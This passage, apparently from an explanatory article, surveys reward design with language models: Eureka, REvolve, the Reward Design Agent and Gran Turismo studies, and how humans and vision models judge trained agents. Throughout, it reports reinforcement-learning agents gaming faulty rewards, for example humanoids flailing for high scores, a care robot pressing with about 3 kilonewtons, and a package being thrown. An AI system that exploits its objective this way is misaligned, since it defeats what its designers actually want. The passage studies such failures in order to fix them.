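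They also trained agents on the repaired reward for longer. The true reward stayed the same or improved in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but eventually fell in the insulin task. The repair had corrected the faults that earlier agents exploited, but longer training led to behaviour that the comparisons had not covered. Such a reward needs more comparisons whenever the agent becomes substantially stronger.

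A program, not people, made the comparisons in these tests. It based them on the hidden true reward, with some random error, so they reflected everything in that reward, including the political cost of restrictions. A real official comparing two simulated epidemics might overlook that cost, and the repaired reward would then omit it too.

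## Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to do much of the trial and error that misled many practitioners in Hungry Thirsty. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short description of a task and the source code of its simulator, with any existing reward removed, and asked it to write a reward function in Python.

GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards. The system trains an agent on each candidate that runs without errors, and scores the agents with a separate measure of success that comes with the task. It sends the reward behind the best agent back to GPT-4, along with the values each term took during training. These values show which terms the agent learned to increase and which barely changed. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions, and the process runs for five rounds. On nine of the tasks, leaving the values out of the feedback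 lowered the average result by 28.6%.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, includes a run of this loop in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks for coding errors. After a million training steps each, the best agent pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none, so passing the checks is little evidence that a reward will work. Eureka kept the best reward, which had terms for reaching, pressing and centring, and the model revised it.

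Most of these rewards are weighted sums, partly because the instructions often ask for one. Ma, Liang and colleagues print an example for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation:

0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty

The first two terms reward matching the orientation and keeping a fingertip near the object. The spin penalty is exp(−5(v − 0.5)) when the object's angular speed v is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so it discourages slow turning and hardly affects fast spinning. An engineer can find this fault by reading the code, but finding it in a reward stored in a neural network would be much harder. Eureka doesn't check for such faults, because it selects rewards by score alone.

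A good score can be misleading. To interpret it, we need to know whether language models write higher-scoring rewards than people do, whether the score measures what people want, and whether a judge watching the behaviour on video can see what the score leaves out.

### Model-written rewards against human ones

Ma, Liang and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards, written by GPT-4, outperformed expert rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83%, or 24 tasks, appears to include ties, judging by their detailed results. Eureka could try up to 400 candidates per task and choose among them using the same score as the final comparison, while each human reward was a single finished function. The result therefore reflects how much Eureka searched as well as how good GPT-4's ideas were.

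*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, in a racing game. It compares model-written rewards with the reward used to train GT Sophy, a racing agent that beats top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined that reward over time. With one car on one track, the model-written rewards produced a better racer than GT Sophy in 3 of 10 runs. The comparison slightly favoured GT Sophy, because the researchers disqualified any agent that collided or left the track for longer than GT Sophy's own agents had.

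Eureka did better when it started from a human-written reward than from scratch, even if that reward was poor. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. If so, the model helps mainly by choosing the weights and formulas, and people still contribute useful features.

Later methods mostly change how the search moves from one candidate to the next. Some keep a population of rewards and combine parts of two to make a new one, and others explore a tree of revisions. *R²E* (2026) gives the language model several specialised roles. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) points out that Eureka and four of its successors all fix their rules for choosing and changing candidates before the search begins.

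*A Bird's-Eye View* compares six of these methods on up to 21 simulated tasks, with the same language model writing every reward. Five of the six trained 40 agents per search. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the Reward Design Agent on the fourth. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another. The sixth method trained about a tenth as many agents and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected.

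They also tested 30 design choices, one at a time, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each agent that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the model
- scoring candidates by success at the task
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation

Many of the other results were inconclusive, so some of those choices may help a little. When the researchers added five simple choices to the Reward Design Agent, the new version ranked above the original. A variant that also had access to the benchmark's own reward ranked above all six published methods.

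Extra rounds of revision brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly retune the coefficients. As further evidence, they measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward. On one set of tasks, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. This is weak support, because a reward can change a lot and still be just as far from the benchmark's.

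The Gran Turismo study has more direct evidence. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues adjusted the weights of all the generated rewards to match the best one as closely as possible, and the average correlation rose to nearly 1. The rewards therefore had mostly the same terms and differed mainly in their weights. In a search like this, an attribute missing from the first drafts will probably stay missing unless the feedback draws attention to it.

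### When a high score looks wrong

Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a task's measure of success may not fully match what people want. To check this, two of the 2026 benchmark's authors rated 257 video clips of trained agents. They judged whether each agent had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. They did not know which method had produced each clip.

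Some of the clearest failures came from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoids. Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, which is supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the published examples show the robots flailing. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the reward is at fault, not only the learning algorithm.

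The reference reward for walking multiplies terms for posture, forward speed and low control effort. Because the terms are multiplied, a robot can't make up for a fall with speed, but none of them measures its stride.

Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, produced a more dangerous case. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so those terms must count too little or have the wrong mathematical form. The robot scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences.

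The table compares the raters' judgements of completion with the benchmark scores. Both run from 0 to 1, and the correlation measures how similarly they rank the clips.

| Tasks | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (care) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
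| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have opposite causes. On HumanoidBench, the raters were harsher than the score because it rewarded movement that they did not regard as walking or crawling. On Assistax, they were more lenient than the score because they saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right place. The low correlation is therefore evidence against the score on HumanoidBench, but largely evidence against judging by eye on Assistax.

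Across all tasks, benchmark scores correlated at 0.58 with ratings of completion and 0.47 with ratings of naturalness. The raters also agreed with each other less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83), though those figures come from only 17 and 24 clips respectively. The study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. The true correlation for Assistax could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.76. Most agents that finished their task also looked acceptable, but 11 of the 75 clips with high ratings for completion had very low ratings for naturalness.

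A formula can also hide a failure that a simple count would show. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) trained simulated cars with rewards written by a language model and tested the best reward in heavier traffic. The car scored 0.68 on their hand-written measure of driving quality, and a human driver scored 0.75. But the car lasted an average of only 135 steps, while the human completed all 1,000.

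### What a judge can see on video

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score in Eureka's loop with the judgement of a vision model, which interprets images as well as text. The model first divides the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward as a weighted sum of terms for them. After training, it examines 20 frames from each attempt and the value of each reward term. It marks every subtask as a success, a partial success or a failure, and explains why. It then revises the subtasks and the reward.

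In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package, and an early version of the new system's reward led it to lean on the package with its torso. The vision model detected the leaning and replaced part of the reward's sum with a product, so that forward progress counted only in proportion to hand contact. Over the rounds, the robot's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

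Across four humanoid tasks, this measure averaged 0.70 for the new system, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for human-written rewards. The task completion rate was 42% for the new system, slightly higher for Eureka and 8% for human-written rewards. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, the new system and Eureka had similar results on both measures.

Another vision model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the robots followed instructions. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one in the loop to reduce bias, but a fault that both models miss would not lower the rating.

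The revised reward for the package has such a fault. Its term for hand contact measures how close each hand is to the centre of the package's rear face, not whether the hand touches it, and falls by about 63% for every 20 centimetres. Two palms placed on the package 40 centimetres apart score 0.36, while two hands together in the air 10 centimetres behind it score 0.60. The vision model also receives these values as evidence when it judges the next attempt.

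The Gran Turismo study shows how much a vision model can depend on data other than images. With both video and recorded race data, such as speeds and positions, GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges on 74% of comparisons. It agreed on 71% with the data alone and 63% with video alone; guessing would give 50%. The human judges, who saw only video, agreed with one another 79% of the time.

In the 2026 benchmark, a more recent vision model was about as accurate as the human raters on clips with low and middling scores. On clips with high scores, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. These differences are tentative, but if they hold, the model is a less useful judge when agents perform well. Some camera angles also hid the outcome, and the model rated those clips anyway. People noticed the problem and had the clips filmed again.

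Contact is especially hard to judge from images. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested whether three vision models could tell if a robot was safely clear of its surroundings, touching something or about to hit it. The best result was an average accuracy of 56% across these categories. Giving the models depth images didn't reliably help.

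The amount of force is even harder to judge. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) examined the internal signals of models trained on images and video. The signals showed whether there was contact but understated the difference between strong and weak forces. In three of four comparisons, further training on robot data had no measurable effect.

A dangerous force can also be very brief. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) documents a robot that completed its task after a spike in contact force lasting no more than one control step. An Assistax attempt has 1,000 steps, and the vision judge in the 2026 benchmark saw 20 evenly spaced frames. A one-step spike would therefore fall between frames 98% of the time, even if it were plainly visible. A force sensor in the simulator would record the force at every step, so a designer who cares about force should measure it directly. The 2026 benchmark paper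 also recommends giving vision judges the relevant data, such as speed when the task is to move fast.

### Asking people about the manner

People can still judge many things that are hard to put into a formula. Ma, Liang and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The new gait was slightly slower but looked safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the gait with the best score.

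Hazra and colleagues based the whole search on human judgements. They argue that Eureka depends on a good measure of success, and that someone who could write one could probably have written a good reward too. In their method, REvolve, people watch pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better one and tick boxes to say what they liked or what needs work. Software turns the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and GPT-4 changes or combines the rewards used to train the preferred agents.

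A new group of people then compared the finished driving agents. The REvolve agent was rated 1575 and a human driver 1586, which means viewers should prefer the human only about 52% of the time. An agent trained on an expert's reward was rated 1397. Human feedback also helped when the search method was the same. Eureka's driving agent was rated 1499 with human feedback and 1411 with a hand-written measure. The results are encouraging, but Hazra and colleagues ran each search only twice. A reward people like in one setting can also fail in another, as it did for the car that lasted 135 steps in heavier traffic.

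Human feedback takes a lot of work at this scale. Ten people each judged 20 pairs per round, or 1,400 comparisons over seven rounds. The Gran Turismo researchers needed much less human feedback because a vision model compared the agents in each round, and one researcher wrote comments only on the winner. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. They checked rule-following and sportsmanship by measuring how long a car spent touching other cars or off the track.

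| Method | Runs whose final agent stayed within the limits |
|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 |
| One reward per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 |

The person's comments seem to have made more difference than the number of rewards. However, all the comments came from one researcher who knew the game well. The limits also cover only part of good sportsmanship, since a driver could intimidate others without touching them.

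The researchers also tried to save training time by using the trajectory alignment coefficient to discard rewards that disagreed with the vision model's earlier comparisons. The coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict the later judgements clearly better than chance, but each run collected at most 40.

Language models can also comment on candidates without choosing the winner. In *Debate2Create* (2026), language models design both a robot's body and its reward, and four judges comment on speed, stability, energy use and novelty. The system then selects the candidate with the greatest average distance from its starting point over the attempt. A persuasive but mistaken judge therefore can't make a bad candidate win. But if a lurching robot gets farther than a steady one by this measure, it wins whatever the stability judge writes. Many of the resulting rewards contain the same smoothness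 and posture terms that engineers write by hand for legged robots.

All these methods also depend on what the simulator records. Lee and colleagues instruct their model to use only quantities that the simulator's code already provides. The model could therefore penalise path C for passing too close to the person in the chair only if the simulator recorded that person's position.
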